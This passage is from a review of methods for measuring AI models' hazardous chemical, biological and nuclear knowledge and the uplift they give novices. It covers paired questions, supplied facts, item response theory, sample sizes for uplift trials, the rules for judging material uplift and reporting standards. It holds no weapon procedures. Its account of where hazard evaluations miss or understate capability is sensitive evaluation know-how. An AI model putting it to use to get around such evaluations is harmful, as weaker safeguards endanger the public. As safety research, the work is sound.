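A cheaper option is to train pairs of small models at several sizes, one with the hazardous material and one without, and measure how the gap within each pair changes with size. This would work for stored knowledge if the trend is smooth, but it could miss an ability to reconstruct facts that appears only in much larger models. Developers could also get both models from one training run, for example by confining hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that they can switch off. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a technique that has this advantage over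 filtering and is intended to let developers offer the full version only to trusted users. An evaluator could use open-book questions and training on unrelated material to check that the restricted version really lacks the knowledge, then compare the two versions directly.

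## Separating knowledge from reasoning with paired questions and statistical models

Other methods cost less than training a filtered twin because they work on models that are already trained and need no human volunteers. Some change the question or supply the facts it requires, while others look for patterns in scores across many models. Most of the work uses ordinary science questions, so evaluators would have to adapt the methods to hazard-related proxy tasks.

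### Two problems with the same steps

If a model solves a physics problem but fails a chemistry problem that takes the same steps, it probably lacks some chemistry knowledge. *ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) applies this idea to 144 pairs of problems, with the two problems in each pair coming from different sciences. Their solutions should follow the same steps but share no formulas, constants or other specialist facts.

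One pair asks for the pressure of 2 moles of an ideal gas that fill 49.2 litres at 300 kelvin, and for the pH of a weak acid with a concentration of 0.10 and a dissociation constant of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. In both cases, the model has to recall a formula, put in the numbers and calculate:

$$P = \frac{nRT}{V} = \frac{2.0 \times 0.0821 \times 300}{49.2} \approx 1.0 \text{ atm}$$

$$\text{pH} = -\log_{10}\sqrt{K_a C} = -\log_{10}\sqrt{1.8 \times 10^{-5} \times 0.10} \approx 2.9$$

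Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to study reasoning modes, in which a model writes out long working before it answers. A gain is a problem that the model gets right with the mode on and wrong with it off. If the mode made the model better at carrying out the steps, it should produce gains on both problems in a pair. The researchers therefore attribute a gain on only one of them to knowledge. With *k*₁ for the number of pairs with one gain and *k*₂ for the number with two, the share of gains due to knowledge is

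$$p_{\text{know}} = \frac{k_1}{k_1 + k_2}$$

Suppose a model fails both the gas problem and the acid problem with the mode off. If it solves both with the mode on, the pair counts toward *k*₂. If it solves only the gas problem, the pair counts toward *k*₁, because the mode presumably helped the model recall the gas law but couldn't supply an acid formula the model didn't know.

The researchers switched reasoning mode on and off in the same model for two comparisons, and compared a reasoning model with a standard one for three more. Of the 69 pairs with any gain, 63 had a gain on only one problem, so *p*<sub>know</sub> was 91%. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning on short science problems mostly helps models retrieve facts.

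However, random changes would give almost the same figure. The 69 pairs contain 75 gains. If these had fallen at random among the 288 problems in each comparison, only about two pairs would have had two gains, and *p*<sub>know</sub> would have been about 97%. Six pairs had two gains, which is slight evidence that reasoning improved, but most of that evidence comes from a comparison between two different models. The results for the two models with a switch look random, as one gained 21 problems and lost 20, and the other gained 8 and lost 9.

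The measure also misclassifies some real improvements in reasoning. If a model already solves the gas problem with the mode off, it can improve only on the acid problem, and the measure counts that improvement as knowledge even if better reasoning caused it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the models with a switch, solved 62% of the problems with the mode off, so it must often have been in this position.

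Well-matched pairs are also hard to write. The acid problem requires a square root and a logarithm, while the gas problem requires only multiplication and division. In another published pair, a problem about flow through a pipe gives diameters that the model has to square, but its partner gives the areas directly. A third pair consists of two statistics problems that need the same theorem, so they share the knowledge that was supposed to differ. The answer key for one of them also wrongly repeats its partner's answer, 0.6247, when the correct value is about 0.88. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the partner problems and three models checked them. Specialists who reviewed a sample mostly agreed with the checks, so such errors may be uncommon, but an error in one problem can easily be mistaken for a difference in knowledge.

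#### Pairs for hazard-related questions

An evaluator of hazards would do better to compare a model's scores on paired questions than to look at its gains from a reasoning mode. For each proxy question, specialists could write a partner with the same structure in a harmless field, using facts the model has been shown to know. A model that solves the partner but fails the proxy question probably lacks hazard-related knowledge. If it fails both, it may be unable to carry out the reasoning steps. If it solves both, it has the knowledge and reasoning the proxy question requires, but the pair can't show how much each contributed.

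Setting the partner problem in a harmless field also limits sensitive material. Liu and colleagues recommend that biosecurity benchmarks measure dual-use abilities while minimising information hazards, meaning the risk that the test itself teaches something dangerous. The evaluator could check that the two problems are equally hard by giving people the facts for both and seeing whether they solve them equally often. IsoSci covers only problems with three to five steps and a definite answer, so the method would need more development to cover troubleshooting a failed experiment.

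### Supplying the facts in the prompt

Another approach is to give the model the necessary facts and see which questions it still gets wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, call their version KRUX. They have one model work through a question, then have the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 extract the facts from its reasoning. Each fact must be general, make sense by itself, and neither refer to the question nor reveal the answer. They then give the model being tested the list of facts, followed by the question.

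If the score rises when the model is given the facts, the model had lacked or failed to recall knowledge it needed. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to limits of reasoning. Unlike the passages in the open-book tests of filtered models, the facts do not contain the answer, so the model still has to combine them.

The table shows GPQA scores for two small models and for versions the researchers trained further on worked solutions in mathematics and science. The facts came from DeepSeek-R1's working.

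| Model | Without the facts | With the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning-trained | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning-trained | 39.4% | 54.7% |

The facts helped the ordinary models more than reasoning training did. Facts extracted from the ordinary models' own working made little difference, which suggests the improvement didn't come from the list format.

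The table also gives some evidence on whether reasoning training does more than help models recall facts. If recall were the only benefit, training should help much less once the facts are in the prompt. On GPQA, the benefit for Qwen was 5.5 points without the facts and 7.3 with them, and for Llama it was about 11 points either way. But on MMLU-Pro, supplying the facts reduced the benefit from 6.7 points to 2.8 for Qwen and from 16.1 to 12.2 for Llama. Recall therefore seems to explain part of the benefit on MMLU-Pro but little of it on GPQA.

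Li and colleagues studied recall more directly with versions of the models that they had trained only on mathematics. These versions scored about as well as the originals when quizzed on individual facts, but the facts in their reasoning were more useful. On MMLU-Pro, the original Qwen scored 59.0% when given facts from its own reasoning and 63.7% when given facts from the mathematics-trained version's reasoning. The training had apparently made the model better at finding relevant facts it had already learned. A low score without supplied facts therefore doesn't prove that a model never learned them, and better reasoning could later bring them out.

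#### Reading the remaining errors

With the facts supplied, the ordinary Llama model still got 56% of the GPQA questions wrong. After correction for a guessing floor of 25%, it solved about a quarter of them, so roughly three quarters could count as reasoning failures. That estimate is probably too high, because the facts came from DeepSeek-R1's working, which may have lacked a necessary fact or contained a false one if DeepSeek-R1 misunderstood the question. An evaluator could reduce this problem by using only questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and having a specialist check that the list of facts is complete.

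A model's improvement when given the facts can also overstate how much knowledge it lacked, because a short list shows the model which facts are relevant, and choosing them is part of the reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a further check with facts from other questions on the same subject mixed in. With enough true but irrelevant facts in the list, a model has to do more of the selection itself.

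For hazard-related questions, the list of facts could be more dangerous than the question, because it puts everything a person needs in one place. Evaluators should therefore use proxy questions, keep the lists private and have specialists write the lists if the source model refuses. They would also have to show that the method works for hazardous topics, since Li and colleagues excluded "weapon science" from their questions as outside mainstream science and engineering.

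### Estimating two abilities from patterns of answers

Neither of these methods uses the fact that some questions reveal more about a model than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations, estimates the properties of the questions and the test-takers together. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

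Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. σ is the same function as in METR's time-horizon formula, where task length served as the difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. If *a* is 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so a single answer is much stronger evidence of the model's ability.

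For multiple-choice questions, the formula also needs a guessing floor *c*:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Leaving out the 25% guessing floor can create a false pattern. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 openly available models to MMLU's 14,042 questions. Longer chains of reasoning in science questions seemed to reduce stronger models' performance much more, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and the effect of longer chains. But simulated models without this weakness gave a correlation of −0.90, because weak models were already close to 25% and had little room to fall. When Paquin and Jain included the floor in the formula, only a small effect remained.

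#### Three models in eight areas of science

An evaluator can estimate knowledge and reasoning separately by writing different questions for each and fitting the formula twice. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) did this in eight areas, from molecular simulation to identifying an unknown compound. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B as agents, using software that let the models use tools over many steps. Specialists wrote 20 to 106 knowledge questions and 20 to 29 reasoning questions for each area.

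The fits gave each model a knowledge ability θ<sub>K</sub> and a reasoning ability θ<sub>R</sub> in each area. The researchers then used both to predict *p*, the chance that the agent would complete a task:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \lambda\theta_K + \psi\theta_R + \text{other terms}$$

The weights λ and ψ measure how strongly success depends on each ability. In the version the researchers selected, these weights and the starting level α could vary by area and by how open-ended the task was. The other terms account for the individual task, the agent software and how fully that software described the tools.

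According to the main text, reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success. The abstract attributes the same 41.4% to the statistical model as a whole. The appendix gives 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning together, with an interval whose lower bound is 41.4%. These figures don't establish how much reasoning alone contributed.

The scores in three of the areas show why it is hard to tell. The task success figures are for the simplest version of each task, and the ranges cover both kinds of agent software.

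| Area | Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying dissolved metals | Knowledge | 70% | 25% | 60% |
| | Reasoning | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| | Task success | 56–60% | 6% | 16% |
| Operating an atomic force microscope | Knowledge | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| | Reasoning | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| | Task success | 100% | 20–60% | 0–20% |
| Molecular simulation | Knowledge | 90% | 90% | 95% |
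| | Reasoning | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| | Task success | 53–80% | 7–13% | 7–60% |

In the dissolved-metals work, each model's knowledge score is almost identical to its reasoning score, so either could explain which models succeeded. The microscope results favour reasoning, since all three models had the same knowledge score, but the best and worst reasoning scores differed by only three questions out of 20. In molecular simulation, the models barely differed on either set of questions but differed widely on the tasks, so something else must have affected their performance.

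One possible factor is the agent software. GPT-OSS-120B completed 7% of the simulation tasks with one kind of software and 60% with the other. In another area, where agents placed molecules on a surface, its completion rate rose from 0% to 100%. The researchers report that software explains only 1.5% of the variation, but this average across models can hide a large effect on one of them. An evaluator who tested GPT-OSS-120B with only the worse software could have mistaken a problem with the format for a lack of knowledge or reasoning.

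The comparison also included too few models to separate the two abilities reliably. For each area and level of openness, the researchers estimated the formula's starting level and two weights from only three models. Three adjustable numbers can usually match three average success rates exactly, so the split between knowledge and reasoning depends heavily on the researchers' statistical assumptions and on patterns borrowed from other areas. The predictions agreed closely with the observed results, but the check left out one result at a time and kept others from the same models and tasks, so it does not show how well the formula would predict the success of a fourth model.

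#### What a hazard version would need

Some developers already divide their tests in a way that suits the formula. *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, for example, groups its biology tests under knowledge and experimental design. To fit the formula to such tests, an evaluator would need each model's answer to every question, for dozens of models with different strengths. Filtered models would be especially useful because they have less knowledge than other models with similar reasoning.

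Specialists would still have to decide which questions test knowledge and which test reasoning. Paquin and Jain tried to predict the difficulty of MMLU questions from their wording, using nine measures such as the length of the reasoning chain and the number of names. The measures explained about 7% of the variation in difficulty among science and mathematics questions and 4% among the others. A program that sorted hazard questions by their wording would therefore miss most of what makes them difficult.

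### Predicting the hazard score from general ability

An evaluator can check whether a model does better on a hazard test than its other scores would suggest, instead of sorting questions. The idea goes back at least to *Safetywashing* (2024), which combined models' results on general tests into a "capabilities score" and compared it with their results on safety tests. About half of the safety tests closely tracked general ability. On measures of weaponisation risk, however, more capable models appeared less safe. They probably knew more hazardous material, which such tests usually count as less safe.

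The Epoch Capabilities Index, a more recent general score from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks and adjusts for differences in their difficulty. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general index scores would predict, although the mathematics gap was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The same kind of comparison could show whether a model is unusually good at hazard-related biology for its general ability.

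#### A model 12 points above its prediction

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has scores for 30 models on a hazard test and fits a straight line to predict them from a general index *g*:

$$\text{predicted score} = 40 + 0.8\,(g - 140)$$

A new model has an index of 150, so its predicted score is 48%. It actually scores 60%, which leaves a remainder of 12 points.

Whether 12 points is unusual depends on how close other models' scores are to the line. Epoch AI found that correlations between single benchmarks and its index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. If scores on the hazard test have a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.90 means that predictions are typically off by 6.5 points (15 × √(1 − 0.90²)), so 12 points is nearly twice the typical error. At a correlation of 0.46, the typical error is 13 points, so 12 points is not unusual.

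A large remainder has several possible causes. The model may have trained on more hazardous text, or may be good at biology in general. It may have seen the test questions, or the other models may have refused some of them and lowered the line. To test the biology explanation, the evaluator could add a harmless biology test to the prediction. If this raises the predicted score from 48% to 57%, only 3 of the remainder's 12 points are specific to the hazard test. To test the last two explanations, the evaluator would have to search for leaked questions and count the other models' refusals.

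The 48 points that the general index predicted don't measure reasoning alone, because scores on general tests also depend on stored knowledge, and models that remember more about everything will usually remember more about hazards. For the same reason, a remainder of zero isn't reassuring. It means that the model knows as much about the hazard as its general ability would predict, which could be a great deal.

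An evaluator would need hazard-test scores from many models tested under the same conditions, and should leave the hazard test out of the index and the new model out of the fit. It would also help to try the method on a filtered model, whose hazard score should fall well below the fitted line because filtering lowers hazard scores far more than general ones. If it doesn't, the method probably isn't sensitive enough to detect extra hazardous knowledge in other models.

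### Whether the two abilities are too closely linked

Both statistical approaches depend on models having different strengths. If models with more knowledge always reasoned better too, nobody could separate the two from scores alone. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large common pattern in benchmark scores and a second that was only borderline significant. Earlier studies disagree about how many abilities there are. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three abilities, including reasoning, with another from the same year that found a single general ability.

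The strongest figure for this objection comes from the MMLU audit. Paquin and Jain divided the questions into science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and everything else, then estimated each model's ability on each group. The two abilities correlated at 0.965 across the 1,000 models, so they shared 93% of their variation (0.965²).

The formula still predicted held-out answers better with two abilities than with one, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the second ability raised the probability that the formula gave to the actual answers by only about 0.03% on average. For most models, an evaluator would learn almost nothing new from a second ability score.

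There were exceptions, however. The gap between a model's two standardised abilities had a standard deviation of 0.19, but Qwen2-72B was 0.88 stronger in STEM. Safety evaluators are looking for such exceptions, for example a model with an unusual amount of hazardous knowledge. They are rare when the two abilities correlate highly across all models, but they can still be detected.

The correlation also doesn't directly measure how closely knowledge and reasoning are related. Paquin and Jain call the division imperfect, since college biology requires a lot of recall and formal logic falls outside STEM. When both groups of questions mix the two abilities, their scores will be closely related even if the abilities are less so. Suppose STEM scores reflect 60% reasoning and 40% knowledge, non-STEM scores reflect 30% reasoning and 70% knowledge, and both abilities vary equally between models. A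 correlation of 0.67 between knowledge and reasoning would then produce the observed 0.965. These proportions are invented, but they show that the audit is compatible with a much weaker link between the two abilities.

The range of models also affects the correlation. The models in the audit had between 3.2 million and more than 180 billion parameters, and a very large model will beat a very small one on almost any test. Epoch AI points out that including models released years apart also raises correlations. If an evaluator studied a group of similar models whose shared ability varied only a fifth as much, while their particular strengths varied as before, the correlation of 0.965 would fall to about 0.52. Models of similar general ability are therefore better for separating knowledge from reasoning, though there may be too few of them for a precise estimate.

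Paired questions and supplied facts avoid most of this difficulty because the evaluator changes what a question requires or what information the model is given. Even if knowledge and reasoning rose together in every model released, supplying a missing fact would still show whether a particular model can use it. The result depends on how well the pairs match and how complete the facts are, and specialists can check both without testing hundreds of models.

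## Deciding whether a difference counts, and reporting it

Once an evaluator has scores from novices with and without a model, they have to decide whether the difference is real and whether it is large enough to affect the model's release. A trial with too few people can easily miss a real difference, and a developer reassured by that result may release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

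### How many novices a trial needs

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the internet-only group completed all three core tasks. Suppose that a model would double this rate to 13.2%, and that an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling with an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the success rates without and with the model, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

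$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. For a doubling, this gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0616 + 0.1146)}{0.066^2} \approx 318$$

The evaluator would therefore need about 320 novices per group, or 640 in total. Hong and colleagues had 76 in one group and 77 in the other, in what they describe as the largest public trial of its kind. By the same formula, a trial of that size would detect a doubling of the success rate slightly more than a quarter of the time. It would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model raised the success rate to about 22%, more than three times the starting rate.

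The required number falls quickly as the effect gets larger. The last row of the table is only a rough guide, because the formula becomes unreliable when a group has very few successes.

| Increase from 6.6% | Success rate with the model | Novices per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9.9% | 1,090 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 320 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | 100 |
| 5 times | 33.0% | 32 |

Stricter standards require more participants. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detection, which would raise the number needed to detect a doubling to about 525 per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes keeping the chance of detection at 80% but lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, which would require about 540. Combining the 95% chance of detection with the 0.5% false-alarm rate would require about 800.

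The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that price, 640 novices would cost almost $8 million, although a larger trial could spread some of its fixed costs over more people.

Choosing a different task can save more money than negotiating a lower price. Hong and colleagues had expected about three times as many successes in the internet-only group as they got. If 20% of that group had succeeded, 79 people per group would have been enough to detect a doubling to 40%. Graded scores also help, because they count partial progress. About 63 people per group would be enough to detect an increase of half a standard deviation in scores.

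Few existing studies are large enough to detect a doubling from a low starting rate. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run human uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each group and a starting rate of 6.6%, the increase would have to be almost fourfold for an evaluator to detect it reliably.

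A small trial that finds a significant effect probably overstates it. With 77 people per group and a true doubling, the true gain is 6.6 points, but the observed gain would have to be about 9 points to reach significance, so every trial that found the effect would overstate it. Evaluators who publish only their significant results would therefore exaggerate uplift, while their non-significant results could leave developers too confident.

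### What a non-significant result excludes

A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one, so the evaluator has to check the confidence interval. In the Active Site trial, the interval for the gain in success on the core tasks had an upper limit of 6.9 percentage points. The trial therefore excluded a tripling of the success rate (a gain of 13.2 points) with reasonable confidence, but it did not exclude a doubling (a gain of 6.6 points), which was just inside the interval.

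To use the interval in a decision, a developer first has to choose a margin, the smallest gain that would justify stronger safeguards. If the whole interval lies below the margin, the trial has excluded a gain that matters. If the whole interval lies above it, the gain matters. If the margin falls inside the interval, the trial is inconclusive. The Active Site result would exclude a gain that matters on these tasks if the margin were 10 points, but would be inconclusive if it were 5.

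If models made no difference and 6.6% of both groups succeeded, about 220 people per group would give an 80% chance of an interval that excludes a doubling of the success rate. Excluding a gain half as large would take about four times as many people. Supporting a claim of no meaningful uplift can therefore require a larger study than detecting a large effect.

Even a precise result applies only to the people, models and tasks in the study. A specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that researchers have to restrict which routes to misuse participants can take, or they couldn't study any of them. A trial that finds no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

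An average can also hide help to a few people. Suppose a model enables five novices in a hundred to finish a task they would otherwise have failed, but its bad advice causes another five to fail who would have finished without it. The success rate would be the same with or without the model. For safety, the five people it helped may matter more than the average. A trial that tests each person once can't identify them, but an evaluator can check whether results vary more among people with the model than among people without it.

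### The rule in the Amazon and Nemesys Insights study

Gupta and colleagues wrote a rule for deciding when uplift is large enough to count, then applied it in a study of more than 500 volunteers. For each of the four kinds of weapon, they divided the volunteers into three groups. Group A wrote a plan on the first day with only a search engine and revised it on the second day with a model. Group B wrote a plan with the search engine and then stopped. Group C had the model from the start and took part only on the first day.

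This design measures two effects. Generative uplift is the difference between plans people wrote from scratch with the model (group C) and without it (group B, and group A on the first day). Revisionist uplift is the change in group A's plans from the first day to the second.

Two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorist or criminal operations graded each plan without knowing whether the volunteer had used a model. Another grader joined when two scores were at least 3 points apart on an 11-point scale, or at least 30 points apart on a percentage scale. The graders judged how accurate and complete each stage was, how likely it was to succeed, and how likely the authorities were to stop the plan.

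Before grading, facilitators removed phrases that revealed the use of a model, but the writing style may still have revealed it in some plans. Asking the graders to guess each plan's group would have tested this, since graders who can't tell the groups apart should guess correctly about as often as they would by chance.

Uplift counts as material only if at least one measure passes two tests. The difference must be statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of comparisons, and it must equal at least 10% of the scale, which is 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10 or 10 percentage points on an estimate of likelihood. Both tests must hold for both the generative and the revisionist comparisons.

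#### How strict the rule is

Requiring a minimum gain keeps evaluators from treating a trivial difference in a large study as dangerous. In a study with thousands of volunteers, a model that raised the accuracy score by 0.2 points could produce a statistically significant result with no practical importance.

With groups of this size, however, statistical significance was probably the harder test to pass. According to the paper's description, a chemical or biological plan received scores on about 29 measures. If the correction covered all of them, each needed a p-value below about 0.0017. If scores on the 11-point scale had a standard deviation of 2 points, then with 45 chemical plans from group C and 92 written without the model, an observed gain would have to be about 1.1 points to be significant. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 1.4 points. A true gain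 of exactly 1 point would count as material, but the study would usually miss it.

The rule treats a result that is too uncertain the same as one that shows no uplift. If the estimated gain were 1.5 points with an interval from −0.2 to 3.2, the uplift would not count as material, even though the best estimate is above the threshold. A developer who considers a missed danger worse than a false alarm should classify this result as undecided and collect more data or strengthen the safeguards.

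Requiring both kinds of uplift makes missing a real effect even more likely. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. A model that was very good at helping people start a plan but poor at improving one they had already written would also fail the rule, even though a real attacker could use it from the start. This is a practical concern because Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions for the two kinds of uplift in at least one domain.

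The revisionist comparison also has no control group, because nobody revised a plan without the model. Group A had four more hours on the second day, and people usually improve a draft when they return to it, so the change in group A's scores combines the effect of the model with the effect of extra time. Asking group B to return for a second day with only the search engine would have separated the two effects.

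### Expert-level instruction without material uplift

Gupta and colleagues also had specialists judge whether the model's instruction was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in the field. The model met this criterion if at least 10% of the rated material reached that level. The table shows the results with the group sizes.

| Hazard | Plans without the model | Plans written with it | Plans revised with it | Rated expert-level | Material uplift |
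|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 92 | 45 | 45 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 90 | 49 | 45 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 85 | 35 | 43 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 89 | 46 | 45 | 26% | No |

All four domains passed the test for expert-level instruction, but only the radiological one showed material uplift. The chemical and radiological ratings were almost identical, at 69% and 68%, so ratings alone can't predict uplift.

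The two findings differ because only one involves a comparison. A rating of expert-level instruction describes the quality of the model's output, while material uplift depends on how much better the volunteers' plans were than plans written with a search engine. If good chemical instructions are easy to find online, a model can give expert-level advice and add very little. Expert-level ratings for plans written without the model would have shown whether this was the reason, but Gupta and colleagues did not publish them.

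The volunteers may also have received good advice but left it out of their plans. The paper sometimes describes the rated material as plans and sometimes as conversations with the model. If the specialists rated conversations, an excellent answer from the model would have counted even when the volunteer ignored it.

The gain for radiological weapons was significant even though group C was smallest there, with 35 people. A smaller group needs a larger difference to reach significance, so the gain was probably large compared with the variation between plans. The text reports significant technical gains in plans that volunteers wrote from scratch, but gives less detail about the revised plans, which must also improve under the rule.

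#### Plans that nobody carried out

The graders were predicting how well the plans would work, because nobody could ethically carry them out. Gupta and colleagues call this the study's most basic limitation. They also told the graders to score each stage as if all the earlier stages had succeeded. This keeps a bad first stage from lowering every later score, but it also means that good scores on several stages don't show that the whole plan would work. In the laboratory trial, many novices with models chose the wrong materials, which gives some idea of how much can go wrong between a written plan and a result.

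A separate criterion compared the graders' estimates of success with the record of real plots. For radiological weapons, the graders gave the plans a 23% chance of reaching the point of use, whereas 3 of 42 known plots (7%) had reached it. With so few cases, the true historical rate could plausibly be between 1.5% and 19.5%. A more serious problem is that the graders were guessing about plans, while the historical rate counts the outcomes of real plots. Graders who are generally optimistic would put any model over the threshold, and the criterion includes no internet-only plans that would reveal this optimism.

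#### Figures that do not agree

The paper gives a total of 527 participants, but its group sizes add up to 531. It also gives a total of 67 specialists but lists 46 technical and 32 operational ones, which makes 78. The second discrepancy may arise because, according to the paper, the radiological and nuclear specialists were largely the same people. Counting those 11 only once gives 67.

The inconsistency about the 70% threshold is more important. In the text, the threshold applies to the share of model-assisted plans with at least one instructional exchange, but in a note under the results table it applies to the graders' estimates of success. The radiological estimates, 23% and 21%, pass the thresholds based on historical plots but would fail a 70% threshold, and the study finds uplift overall only if every criterion is met. The appendix supports the version in the text, so the note is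 probably a mistake, but a reader who saw only the table could reach the opposite conclusion about the radiological domain, the only one that raised concern.

### How baselines go out of date

An internet-only group's score shows what people could do with public tools at the time of the trial, so it is a poor baseline for a model released a year or two later.

The most visible change in public tools is the addition of AI to search engines. Some developers try to keep the baseline constant by giving the control group only "2023 level online resources", a phrase *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) takes from Anthropic. This is difficult because blocking AI tools doesn't remove web pages written with a model, and blocking every page written since 2023 would also remove ordinary scientific progress.

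The choice of date can change the size and even the direction of a trend. The scores in this example are invented.

| Year | Novices with current public tools | Novices with the newest model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 2027 | 30% | 45% | 15 points |

Uplift fell from 20 points to 15 when measured against current tools, but rose from 20 to 35 (45 − 10) when measured against the tools of 2025. The first comparison measures what releasing one more model would add. The second measures how much more novices can do than before, which is closer to what the public would want to know. A developer who reports only the first could release a series of models that each add a little, while novices become steadily more capable.

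A specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar effect when developers compare a new model only with other models, since each comparison can look unremarkable while the absolute level becomes dangerous. Reporting both differences would avoid the problem. It would also suit safety frameworks that measure uplift from a fixed date or from a world without generative AI.

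Novices also get better at using models. Another specialist told Paskov and colleagues that somebody who has never used generative AI may gain very little from it, but could succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Many people therefore misinterpret uplift studies. A trial measures how well people use a model now, but a developer deciding whether to release it needs to know how well they will use it over the next few years. Including some experienced AI users who are novices in the hazardous field would give an early indication of this.

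Novices' scores with a model can become impossible to reproduce if the model is updated and the earlier version is withdrawn. A researcher preparing a cybersecurity study found that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues list a possible remedy: developers could keep a fixed version available for the length of a study and label every version clearly. If a model changes for all participants at once, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing service. If only some participants receive the update, the comparison also becomes hard to interpret.

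Evaluators could recruit a new internet-only group every year, but small groups would not detect a gradual change. They would need about 540 novices each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 7% to 12% on a pass-fail task. Written tests with graded scores are cheaper to repeat and could show when a new laboratory baseline is needed.

### What developers should report

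Readers can judge a baseline only if they know who took part and under what conditions. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that system cards often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a long planning exercise. Three of the 16 studies discussed in their interviews were not expected to be published at all, for security or commercial reasons.

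STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed by McCaslin and colleagues with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and a developer can earn partial or full credit for most of them. The criteria cover the quality of the report rather than the test, so a developer could earn full credit by describing a weak baseline honestly.

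The table summarises the requirements for baselines.

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | Recruitment method and likely sources of bias |
| Human scores | A suitable average or other summary | Uncertainty, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent and any problems |
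| No human baseline | A brief reason | Details that support the reason |
| Substitute for a human baseline | Another way to interpret the score | Why the substitute is valid, and the main uncertainties |

OpenAI's o1-preview report gave no human score for ProtocolQA, so the requirement to explain a missing baseline would have applied to it. McCaslin and colleagues expect most valid reasons to be that a human test was infeasible or would not have produced useful information. In those cases, they would let a developer use a panel of specialists to set a score that would cause concern. A developer whose own models are not among the most advanced could instead show that a stronger model scored higher.

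Several of these requirements draw on a 2025 checklist for human baselines by Wei and colleagues. McCaslin and colleagues cite it for advice on setting suitable pay and time limits and on calculating the sample size before recruiting anyone. They also cite its warning that evaluators sometimes shorten the test they give people to save money. If the shorter test has easier questions, the human and model scores can't be compared.

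STREAM's requirements for novices are weaker. McCaslin and colleagues consider expert performance the most useful baseline in most cases, so a developer can satisfy the criteria without testing any novices. The scored criteria also exclude human uplift studies. In an appendix, they advise evaluators to report how they defined a novice, how much experience participants had with AI, and how they kept the control group from using a model, but none of this affects the score. These details matter more than the number of experts with doctorates when the claim is about help to untrained people.

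McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers omit from the public report any details that could help an attacker, show them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. Developers should rarely need to withhold participant numbers, time limits or pay.

#### Stating in advance what would change the conclusion

STREAM also requires developers to say what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must say whether they recorded this before the tests, either publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a developer who would raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions were met. One condition is a gain of at least 30 percentage points for novices.

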